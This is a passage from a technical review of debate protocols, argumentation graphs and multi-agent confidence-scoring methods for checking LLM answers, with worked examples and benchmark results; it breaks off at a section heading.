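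In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change who has to find the error in a debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim a human can judge. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

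Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob had to name the wrong step, he would have a 1% chance of being right. In the new game, he can give every step a 0.99 probability of being true. Since 99 of the 100 steps are true, his estimates are right on average, and Alice cannot pick out an estimate that is wrong.

The protocol also rejects some true arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its steps to be true. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion could still always be false, because exactly one step might be false every time. If each has a probability of 0.999, the conclusion is at least 90% likely. Telling these cases apart requires detecting a difference of 0.009 per step, and nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely.

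Suppose the conclusion needs only 60 of its 100 supporting points to be true. If each point has a probability of 0.90, the conclusion is at least 75.6% likely, however the points depend on each other. Lowering each probability to 0.89 reduces this minimum only to 73.2%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require this robustness, which they call stability. In their example of checking a large change to a program, Alice needs to provide enough tests that the whole set is convincing even if Bob doubts each one.

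The paper proves that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can find one stable argument whose subclaims she can solve. It also proves that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

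The proof assumes that every question has a checkable proof of its answer, whether that answer is yes or no, and that the human judges the smallest subclaims correctly. It also requires Alice to commit to a strategy first and Bob to then adapt to it. Existing language models may not meet any of these conditions.

The proof guarantees that Alice can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, but a stronger prover might find errors that she misses. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated confidence scores.

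A persuasive false argument should fail in this game even if Bob can't find its flaw, because persuasion alone doesn't help Alice show that one of his probabilities is wrong. A true claim also fails if every argument Alice can find for it is unstable. A low score therefore means only that Alice hasn't established the claim. If many true answers depend on unstable arguments, the scores will be too low until someone recalibrates them against known answers.

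### Writing a case for every verdict

A judge can also produce both sides of the argument itself. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) have a model choose a verdict from a fixed list, such as "true" and "false" or a rating from 1 to 5. They then prompt it to write a case for each option as if that option were correct. Finally, they show it each case in turn and record the probability it gives to every option. The score for option i is the average over all n cases:

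uᵢ = (pᵢ₁ + pᵢ₂ + … + pᵢₙ)/n

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to option i after reading the case for option j. An invented example with two judges shows how this works.

| | Probability of "true" after the case for "true" | Probability of "true" after the case for "false" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm judge | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Easily persuaded judge | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

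Both judges give "true" the same probability after reading the case for it, but they give it different probabilities after reading the opposing case. The method labels a verdict low uncertainty if exactly one option's average reaches a set threshold and that option was the judge's original choice. It labels all other verdicts high uncertainty. With n options, the method takes n + n² model calls, which is 6 for a true-or-false verdict and 30 for a five-point scale.

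The table shows results on TruthfulQA, where the judges decided whether answers were truthful. The AUROC values are for the judge's own verdicts and are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded accuracy figures.

| Judge | Accuracy, all verdicts | Accuracy, low uncertainty | Accuracy, high uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 68% | 59% | 0.54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66% | 81% | 60% | 0.60 |
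| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 91% | 50% | 0.76 |

The labels worked well for the largest model but were nearly useless for the smallest. On other tests, ratings labeled low-uncertainty sometimes agreed with human ratings 100% of the time, but often only a few items got that label. On Feedback Collection, a set of responses rated from 1 to 5, all three models reached 100% agreement on low-uncertainty items, but these made up fewer than 10% of the total for each model. On summaries of news articles, Llama-3-70B's accuracy was 26% for low-uncertainty ratings and 25% overall.

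Wagner and colleagues also chose the best threshold separately for each model and test, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new data. They suggest developing a numerical score from the probabilities, which would remove the need for a threshold. For a true-or-false check, the average probability of "true" could be used as the confidence score for the answer being checked, though they report no calibration results.

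This method includes arguments for wrong options by design, some of which may be persuasive. If one of them sways the judge, the averages move closer together and the score correctly shows doubt. But the judge may also favor a wrong option so strongly that even the argument for the right one doesn't sway it. The method would then label a wrong verdict as low uncertainty, much as a direct challenge would fail to change a wrong answer that a model strongly favors.

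The quality of the cases also matters. Wagner and colleagues note that a model sometimes cannot be prompted to write a case for another option, and they count this as a sign of certainty. It could equally mean that the model is bad at arguing for answers other than its own. A different model might write a much stronger case, so a judge that keeps its answer after reading its own arguments could still change it after reading another model's.

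## Computing a score from a graph of arguments

In a debate, the judge decides how far each argument should move the score, but a fixed formula can calculate this instead. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had a model write short arguments for and against a claim and rate the strength of each. A formula then calculated the claim's strength, and they counted the claim as true if the result was above 0.5. They call this system an argumentative language model, or ArgLLM. To check an upstream model's answer this way, a user would first restate the answer as a claim.

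### The graph and the update rule

The formula works on a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which has four parts: a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a list of which support which, and a starting strength between 0 and 1 for each argument. The claim is one of the arguments, and in an ArgLLM the framework is a tree with the claim at its root.

Freedman and colleagues used trees of two sizes. At depth 1, the model writes one supporter and one attacker of the claim. At depth 2, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. In response to a separate prompt, the model rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, and this rating becomes the argument's starting strength. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's stated confidence that it is true.

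Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced the formula, DF-QuAD, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (2016) to help people weigh options in fields such as engineering design. DF-QuAD removes sudden jumps in strength that occurred under an earlier rule, where an option with strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, then rise to a much higher value when someone added one very weak supporter.

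Arguments that nothing attacks or supports keep their starting strengths. For every other argument, DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of its attackers (a₁ to aₙ) into one number, A, and those of its supporters (s₁ to sₘ) into another, S:

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ)

Attackers at 0.8 and 0.5, for example, combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With no attackers A is 0, and with no supporters S is 0. The difference between A and S then moves the argument's starting strength, v, towards 0 or 1:

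if A ≥ S, new strength = v − v(A − S)

if S > A, new strength = v + (1 − v)(S − A)

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.8 and one supporter at 0.6. Its new strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the verdict is false. If someone then adds a counterattack of strength 0.5 against the attacker, the attacker falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which makes it weaker than the supporter. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the verdict changes to true.

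The formula treats every attacker as a separate objection. If the model had written the 0.8 attacker twice in different words, the two would combine to 0.96, and the claim would fall to 0.32 instead of 0.40 without any new objection. Agreement between models with correlated errors causes the same kind of double counting.

### Disputing one argument

Someone who disagrees with an argument can change its strength or add a reply, and see exactly how the claim's strength changes. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly marked a claim as false because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. That argument's reasoning was fallacious, and lowering its strength to 0.5 changed the verdict to true.

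They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening or adding an argument on the claim's side can't lower the claim's strength, and strengthening or adding one on the other side can't raise it. There is no such guarantee when a user asks a model judge to reconsider an argument.

A change may still have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, disputing any of the others leaves A at 1. The tree also shows only how the formula reached its result, not why the model rated an argument at 0.9. Freedman and colleagues left tests with human users for later, so their results don't show whether people's corrections would make the verdicts more accurate overall.

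### Accuracy compared with direct prompting

The main tests used 500 claims from each of three sets, half of them true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. The table averages the published accuracies over seven models, plus GPT-4o on MedClaim.

| Average accuracy (%) | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
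|---|---|---|---|
| Asked "true or false" | 72.4 | 66.4 | 63.5 |
| Asked for a confidence percentage | 72.4 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| Asked to reason step by step | 74.3 | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 2 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| ArgLLM, stated-confidence start, depth 1 | 73.6 | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| ArgLLM, stated-confidence start, depth 2 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 60.8 |

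Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with step-by-step reasoning. That is roughly true when the claim's starting strength is the model's stated confidence, but the arguments contribute very little. The prompt that sets this starting strength is almost identical to the one used for the second row, so that row shows how well the system would do without arguments. Averaged over all 22 combinations of model and claim set, accuracy was 66.4% without arguments, 66.7% with a depth-1 tree and 66.0% with a depth-2 tree.

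At depth 1, only Mistral and Mixtral gained more than two points, both on TruthfulClaim. Freedman and colleagues had used those two models and other claims from TruthfulClaim to choose their prompts, which may have contributed to the gains.

The paper's opening example shows that the arguments can have little effect on a claim's score. Mixtral rated an argument supporting the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" at 0.85 and an argument against it at 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives a starting score of about 0.71.

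When the claim starts with a neutral score, the verdict depends only on the arguments. At depth 1, it depends only on which of the two arguments the model rated higher. Those ratings identified true claims better than chance, but clearly worse than asking the model whether the claim was true.

### Other ways to set the starting strengths

Better starting strengths might make the arguments more useful. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared the model's own ratings with three methods that measure how well ten samples from the model agree:

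- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.
- Eccentricity places the samples on a map of their similarities and measures their average distance from the centre.
- LUQ measures how far each pair of samples agrees or contradicts.

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini on the same three claim sets, using both depths and both starting points for the claim, which made 36 configurations. The model's own ratings gave the highest accuracy in 25 of them, including one tie with LUQ. LUQ was best in 10, and the other two methods were best in one each, though semantic entropy could not be run on GPT-4o-mini. Where the model's own ratings were not best, the difference from the best method was never statistically significant.

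Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling methods were at a disadvantage. The methods' raw scores did not fall between 0 and 1, so the researchers sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. A batch of uniformly good arguments would therefore have received strengths from 0 to 1. Agreement between samples may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a true claim can have several different good arguments in its favour and the model may write the same bad argument for a false claim every time.

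On TruthfulClaim with Gemma 2, at depth 1 and with the claim starting at a neutral strength, the model's own ratings of the arguments gave 68.2% accuracy, while eccentricity gave 50.4%, no better than chance. When the claim started at Gemma's stated confidence, the model's ratings gave 73.2% and eccentricity gave 71.4%. The claim's starting strength largely determined these later results, so eccentricity scored almost as well as the model's ratings despite being a poor way to rate arguments.

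Zhou and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the original prompt. It told the model to write an attacking argument only if the claim might be true, which could have suppressed attacks on obviously false claims. The correction doesn't seem to have had much effect, because the two models that appear in both papers, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini, had similar accuracy in each.

### Reading the strength as a probability

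A final strength of 0.6 doesn't mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. If a claim has only attackers, DF-QuAD gives v(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₙ). This would be the probability that the claim was sound to begin with and that every attack fails, if these events were independent. But when a claim has both attackers and supporters, DF-QuAD subtracts one side from the other, and the result has no such interpretation.

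The result also depends on the formula. Freedman and colleagues tried a second rule, quadratic energy, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total strength and shrinks the effect of small differences. In the worked example above, this rule would give the claim a strength of 0.48 before the counterattack and 0.499 after it, so the verdict would stay false, whereas under DF-QuAD it changes to true. DF-QuAD was slightly more accurate in their tests.

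Any error in the starting strengths carries through to the result. If a claim starts at 0.5, overrating the only argument against it by 0.2 lowers the claim's final strength by 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues used Brier scores, where lower is better, to test how well the strengths worked as probabilities. With the model's own ratings as starting strengths, the ArgLLM scored worse in 11 of the 36 configurations than if it had given every claim 0.5, which yields a score of 0.25. GPT-4o-mini always beat 0.25, with a best score of 0.135, so the problem was worse for the smaller models.

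On StrategyClaim at depth 1, starting each claim at Llama's stated confidence instead of 0.5 raised accuracy from 59.4% to 60.0% but worsened the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324. Llama was probably very confident in many wrong judgements, and the arguments did too little to correct them. Anyone who wants to use an ArgLLM's strengths as confidence scores needs to calibrate them on claims with known answers.

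### Training the ratings

Those known answers can also help improve the ratings. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the claim's final strength back to each argument's starting strength. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used this in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* to train a version of Qwen3-8B to rate arguments. Training moved the final strength towards 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. The system can write any number of arguments on each side, and it marks a claim as uncertain if the claim's final strength is between one third and two thirds.

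They tested it on 750 claims, split evenly among true, false and uncertain, and on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. AVeriTeC contains far more false claims than true ones, so its figures weight the three verdicts equally. The table's last column shows how closely the ratings match the intended order of arguments written to get progressively worse, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Accuracy, 750 claims | Accuracy, AVeriTeC | Agreement with quality order |
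|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% | – |
| Asked directly, trained on correct verdicts | 65.9% | 44.6% | – |
| Arguments, all rated 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% | – |
| Arguments, untrained ratings | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.878 |
| Arguments, trained ratings | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.709 |
| Arguments, ratings also trained on quality | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.921 |

When every argument has the same rating, the score depends only on the number of arguments on each side. The untrained model's ratings improved on this count by just three points on the first set and by almost nothing on AVeriTeC. Training closed the gap with direct prompting, but another version of direct prompting, trained by reinforcement learning, did better on AVeriTeC, with 48.5%.

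The trained ratings gave better verdicts but ranked the arguments' quality less well, possibly because the rater reads the claim along with each argument. It could learn to judge whether the claim is true, then rate the supporting arguments highly if it is and the attacking ones highly if it isn't. Someone disputing an argument would then be changing a number that has little to do with that argument. Further training to rank arguments by quality and to rate paraphrases consistently fixed the ranking, but eliminated the whole improvement in verdicts on the 750 claims.

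### A formula against a judge

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested ArgLLMs with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode off. The task was to predict the outcomes of real debates and discussions, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Over 2,186 predictions, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly and 75.6% when asked to reason step by step. An ArgLLM with a neutral start was right 65.7% of the time at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2.

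A redesigned version of the system writes arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and rates each argument's validity separately from how well it supports or attacks its target. The claim's starting score is a probability from a second model, which is built to return probabilities for a fixed list of options. At depth 2, this version reached 78.4% accuracy, but the second model alone reached 77.0%. With a neutral starting score, accuracy fell to 74.8%.

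Han and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the same arguments, ratings and starting probability, and asked it to judge the outcome in place of the formula. It was right 75.1% of the time, which was 3.3 percentage points lower than the formula and less accurate than the starting probability it was given. This favours a formula over a model judge, but the test covered only one judge model and one kind of task.

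The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident in either outcome, adding the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The published figures imply that among the other 900 or so predictions, the graph corrected about 39 more errors than it introduced, raising accuracy by roughly four percentage points. A user could save money by building the graph only for claims whose starting probability is close to 0.5.

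## Combining confidence from before and after the exchange

When two or more models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, the user gets one set of answers and confidences from before the exchange and another from after. A confidence score can use either set or both. The later set deserves more weight only if the exchange improved it, and several papers argue that exchanges usually bring no improvement.

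### Debate against a simple vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a small model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. In each round of these debates, every copy read all the others' answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Average accuracy (%) | One copy | Vote, no debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
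|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Voting was more accurate than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. The two methods tied at about 73% over the other six tasks. For Llama, voting stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic.

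Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model that represents each copy's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a question has two options, and each urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A copy answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If four of the answers were right, the urn now holds seven balls out of ten for the right answer, compared with five out of ten if only two were right. Averaged over every possible set of answers, the share of balls for the right answer stays at 60%. This makes the share a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current one.

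Voting works in this model because the copies' errors are independent. If five copies answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, each copy is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 67% of the time. The copies have now read the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

The theorem assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies whose responses it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read each other's responses. More importantly, it also assumes that copies count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them, so a flawed argument changes a copy's belief exactly as much as a sound one. Supporters of debate expect sound arguments to be more persuasive. The theorem can't show that they are wrong, because it assumes they are.

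The experiments partly support the model. The copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most tasks. But after five rounds on arithmetic, the majority answer from Qwen's copies was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single copy, so debate probably reduced accuracy there. In a test with different personas, debate did better than voting on professional medicine (84.2% against 82.4% after two rounds) but worse on grade-school math (80.3% against 93.7%).

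Choi and colleagues also changed the debate to favour right answers. When they used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning a right answer, five rounds of debate reached 82.9% accuracy. Without the key, they tried having copies keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Each rule averaged just over 76% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than a vote.

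In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, in seven on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and in four on GSM8K. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, was in a group with one Llama and two copies of the much weaker Mistral. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, and the group with one model of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

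In a martingale, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out on average, but in these debates more answers changed from right to wrong. A model was most likely to change a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes.

These results concern accuracy, and a debate that leaves accuracy unchanged could still improve a confidence score.

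### Adding two models' evidence

Elahi and colleagues measure each model's confidence before and after a two-model exchange, using either its token probabilities or its own rating from 0 to 10, averaged over three attempts. They then convert these numbers into calibrated probabilities using a curve fitted to questions with known answers.

A gate decides which of its two answers each model keeps. The second answer replaces the first only if the model's confidence, measured in log-odds, rose by more than a set amount. Elahi and colleagues chose this threshold using questions with known answers. The last step combines the two kept answers. If L₁ and L₂ are the models' log-odds and w is a discount, then:

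if they agree: combined log-odds = w × (L₁ + L₂)

if they disagree: combined log-odds = w × |L₁ − L₂|

When the models disagree, the system picks the more confident model's answer, and the result is the score for that answer. Setting w to 1 treats the models' errors as independent. A smaller w accounts for the fact that the two models may be partly repeating the same evidence.

Suppose the models' confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, so their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85. The sum is 2.23 and the difference is 0.54. The median discount in the experiments was 0.65, which reduces these to 1.45 and 0.35. Converting back to probabilities gives:

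| Confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| With a discount of 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

After the discount, the second model's agreement raises the score only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the models disagree on a yes-or-no question and the less confident model gave the answer being checked, that answer's score is 1 − 0.59, or 0.41.

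A single discount is crude because it shrinks all the evidence, not just the part the models share. If two models agree with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, treating them as independent gives 0.93, but the discounted score is 0.84, which is lower than the first model's confidence alone even though the second model agreed with it.

The formulas also assume that two wrong answers always match, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If there are four options, the models are independent and wrong answers are spread evenly, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 should give 0.97 when the models agree, because two wrong models would often pick different options. When the models disagree, the score should be 0.57, because both may be wrong. The undiscounted formulas give 0.90 and 0.63, which is too low for agreement and too high for disagreement, so no single discount can correct both.

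### Results for 30 pairs of models

Elahi and colleagues tested six pairs of models on each of five tasks. Besides BoolQ and VAST, the tasks were EZStance (another test of whether a text is for or against something), HatEval (detecting hate speech) and college-level questions from MMLU. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the better single model, with confidence taken from the models' own ratings. The weighted vote combines all four answers, two from each model, using weights learned from known answers.

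| Change in points | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, plain debate | −4.82 | −6.02 | −8.20 | −3.25 | +4.37 |
| F1, gate and fusion | +0.50 | −0.57 | −0.92 | +3.40 | +3.44 |
| AUARC, plain debate | −1.54 | −2.16 | −5.10 | −8.44 | +8.36 |
| AUARC, weighted vote | +7.14 | −2.52 | −2.58 | +0.30 | +12.51 |
| AUARC, gate and fusion | +7.59 | +7.79 | +2.71 | +1.41 | +3.98 |

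Plain debate lowered F1 on four of the five tasks. The gate and fusion avoided most of that loss and raised AUARC on every task. Across all 30 pairs, and for both kinds of confidence, the method had significantly higher AUARC than a single model, plain debate, and a debate held only when the first answers differed.

AUARC rises when answers become more accurate or when the confidence ranking improves. On HatEval and MMLU, AUARC rose about as much as F1 or less, so better ranking may explain little of the gain. On BoolQ and VAST, F1 barely changed, so most of the AUARC gain must come from better ranking.

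The fitted discount had a median of 0.65 and was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, which suggests that treating the models as independent overstates confidence. The median is better evidence of this than the count, because Elahi and colleagues did not allow the discount to exceed 1. The discount may also be correcting other sources of overconfidence, such as the gate's tendency to select second answers whose confidence has risen.

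The discount lowered average ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with the models' own ratings, and left the ranking almost unchanged. Plain debate still had a lower ECE in nine of the ten combinations of task and confidence type, but its Brier score was worse in eight of them because its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

To find out how much the exchange contributed, Elahi and colleagues also combined the two models' first answers without an exchange. With token probabilities, the full method's median AUARC was only 0.08 points higher than this simpler version's, a difference that wasn't significant. With the models' own ratings, it was 0.45 points higher. The full method's median advantage over a single model was 6.11 points with token probabilities and 4.67 with ratings. These figures suggest that nearly all of the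 improvement came from having a second model's answer and confidence, although Elahi and colleagues call the simpler version substantially less effective. It makes sense to try the method without the exchange first, since that saves a round of model calls.

The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters and were prompted to collaborate, not to argue for opposing answers. Stronger models or a more adversarial exchange might produce different results. The method also requires known answers to set the curves, thresholds and discount. The tests used between 195 and 2,354 known answers per task.

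Lin and Hooi's ConfMAD (2025) shows each model the others' calibrated confidence during the debate, then takes the most confident model's final answer. Elahi and colleagues tested only the last step, on debates where the models had not seen each other's confidence. Picking the more confident debater's answer gave an F1 within one point of plain debate's on every task, so it did not reverse the harm done by debating. They did not test whether sharing confidence during the debate would have helped.

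*Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied whether deliberation improves the calibration of individual models, which leaves open how to combine their confidences into one score. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) examined confidence and diversity. Elahi and colleagues cite it among papers suggesting that debate's gains often come more from combining answers than from exchanging reasons.

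### Tracking agreement over several rounds

Models that agree at the end of a debate may have agreed from the start, or some may have changed their answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, tested whether this difference is related to accuracy. Three copies of Qwen3-4B debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and all agreed at the end on 10,696 of them. When no copy had changed its answer, the final answer was right 76.9% of the time. This fell to 49.5% after one change and 38.8% after three or more.

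If no copy changed its answer, the copies must have all agreed from the first round. The published counts imply that debate brought the copies to full agreement on another 2,692 questions, and that only 46% of those answers were right. A score based on final agreement would give both groups of questions the same confidence.

Zhang and colleagues' method, SAUCE, keeps a running estimate that takes the earlier rounds into account. It takes two measurements in each round. Agreement is the share of models that give the most common answer. Token entropy measures how widely each model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the responses, so a higher value means more uncertainty. SAUCE then updates its estimate in three steps:

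1. It multiplies the previous estimate by a number below 1, so that older evidence gradually counts for less.
2. It calculates a weight for the new round by dividing the estimate's current variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, by the sum of that variance and the token entropy.
3. It moves the estimate towards the new level of agreement by that weight. A weight of 0.6, for example, moves it 60% of the way.

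The variance shrinks after each update and grows again before the next. This is a Kalman filter, a standard way to track a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The final score is the average of the estimates from all rounds.

The invented examples below use the published settings for debates. The estimate starts at 0 with a variance of 0.25, and the multiplier is 0.95. Before each update, the method multiplies the variance by 0.95² and adds 0.10.

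| Agreement in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Token entropy in every round | Estimate after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.77, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.1 | 0.26, 0.51, 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.39, 0.60, 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three debates end in full agreement, but late agreement or high entropy lowers the score. High entropy lowers it because the estimate starts at 0 and uncertain responses raise it more slowly. Early agreement counts for more because it affects every later estimate. In the first example, agreement in round 1 has almost twice the weight of agreement in round 3. This weighting probably helps, because the models have influenced each other least in the first round.

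Zhang and colleagues tested SAUCE on five models, using ordinary debates and a system that keeps only the two best-ranked replies in each round. SAUCE's average AUROC ranged from 0.684 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.768 for Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, this was 0.05 to 0.10 above the best of four other methods, which included token probabilities from the final answers. A harder comparison is the average agreement over all rounds, which needs no token probabilities:

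| AUROC in ordinary debates | Average agreement | SAUCE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.666 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.686 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BBEH-mini (harder reasoning) | 0.560 | 0.500 |

The gain is by far the largest for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, the model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used to choose SAUCE's settings. In four of the other five rows, the gain is only 0.015 to 0.032. On BBEH-mini, SAUCE does no better than chance.

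They attribute the improvement to following the debate in sequence, but about half of it remained when they shuffled the rounds of Qwen's MMLU-Pro debates. AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.725, compared with 0.686 for average agreement. Much of the remaining gain may come from SAUCE lowering the score when token entropy is high. Reversing the order of the rounds slightly improved the results for Qwen on BBH.

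SAUCE seems useful for long debates. Over 15 rounds on MMLU-Pro, Qwen's token probabilities rose for both right and wrong answers, until they distinguished the two little better than chance. SAUCE's AUROC levelled off after three rounds instead of falling.

SAUCE's raw scores are not probabilities. In the unanimous debates with three or more changes, the average score was 0.62, but only 38.8% of the answers were right. Zhang and colleagues therefore used Platt scaling, after which SAUCE had a better average Brier score than the other four methods for all five models. The method needs token probabilities and answers that a program can compare, so it would be hard to apply to an essay or a long report.

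### Reading the disagreement

SAUCE and a simple vote ignore the reasons models give for their answers. If three of five models choose the same answer, a vote gives it a confidence of 0.6 whether the other two made a careless mistake or noticed something important. *DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered each question with different instructions, such as to play devil's advocate or to check systematically. They didn't read each other's answers, so the method needs no exchange.

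When the copies disagreed, the same model read all five explanations and rated five features from 0 to 1:

- how much evidence the majority and minority shared
- how much new information the minority added
- how strong the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority's language sounded
- how complex the reasoning was

It also recorded whether the explanations diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit probabilities to known outcomes, combined these features with the vote share to estimate the probability that the majority answer was right.

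Over four sets of questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.802 and an ECE of 0.036. The vote share alone had an AUROC of 0.770 and an ECE of 0.084. Jiang also had a model read all five responses, choose an answer and state its confidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.791 and an ECE of 0.098. The lower ECE is unsurprising, because only the regression had been fitted to known answers. The improvement in AUROC over the vote share is more meaningful, although the vote share did better on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that the copies got right 96% of the time.

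The comparison with the model that read all the responses is less clear, because that model sometimes chose a different answer from the majority, and its confidence was for its own choice. It also ranked answers better (an average AUROC of 0.736 against 0.711) when the vote was most divided, which is when a user would most want help from the content of the arguments.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, removing the rating of the majority's language reduced AUROC the most, from 0.706 to 0.683. The regression may therefore depend more on how confident the majority sounded than on whether the minority had a good argument. Fluent wrong answers could mislead it for the same reason that they can persuade a judge.

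The features seem to work across different kinds of questions. When Jiang trained the regression on three sets and tested it on the fourth, average AUROC stayed at 0.802. So a user might be able to fit the regression to existing questions with known answers, then recalibrate it on a smaller sample of their own.

As described, the method can't distinguish right unanimous answers from wrong ones. About 41% of the questions had no disagreement to analyse, and the method gives all of these the same default ratings. Jiang nevertheless reports an AUROC of 0.59 on the unanimous StrategyQA answers, which is hard to explain from this design.

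Using different models could reduce shared errors. When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen copies with Llama-3.1-8B, the vote share's AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.881 on TruthfulQA and from 0.647 to 0.675 on StrategyQA. With the added features, AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.904 on TruthfulQA but fell from 0.706 to 0.687 on StrategyQA.

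## Challengers with outside evidence or special training

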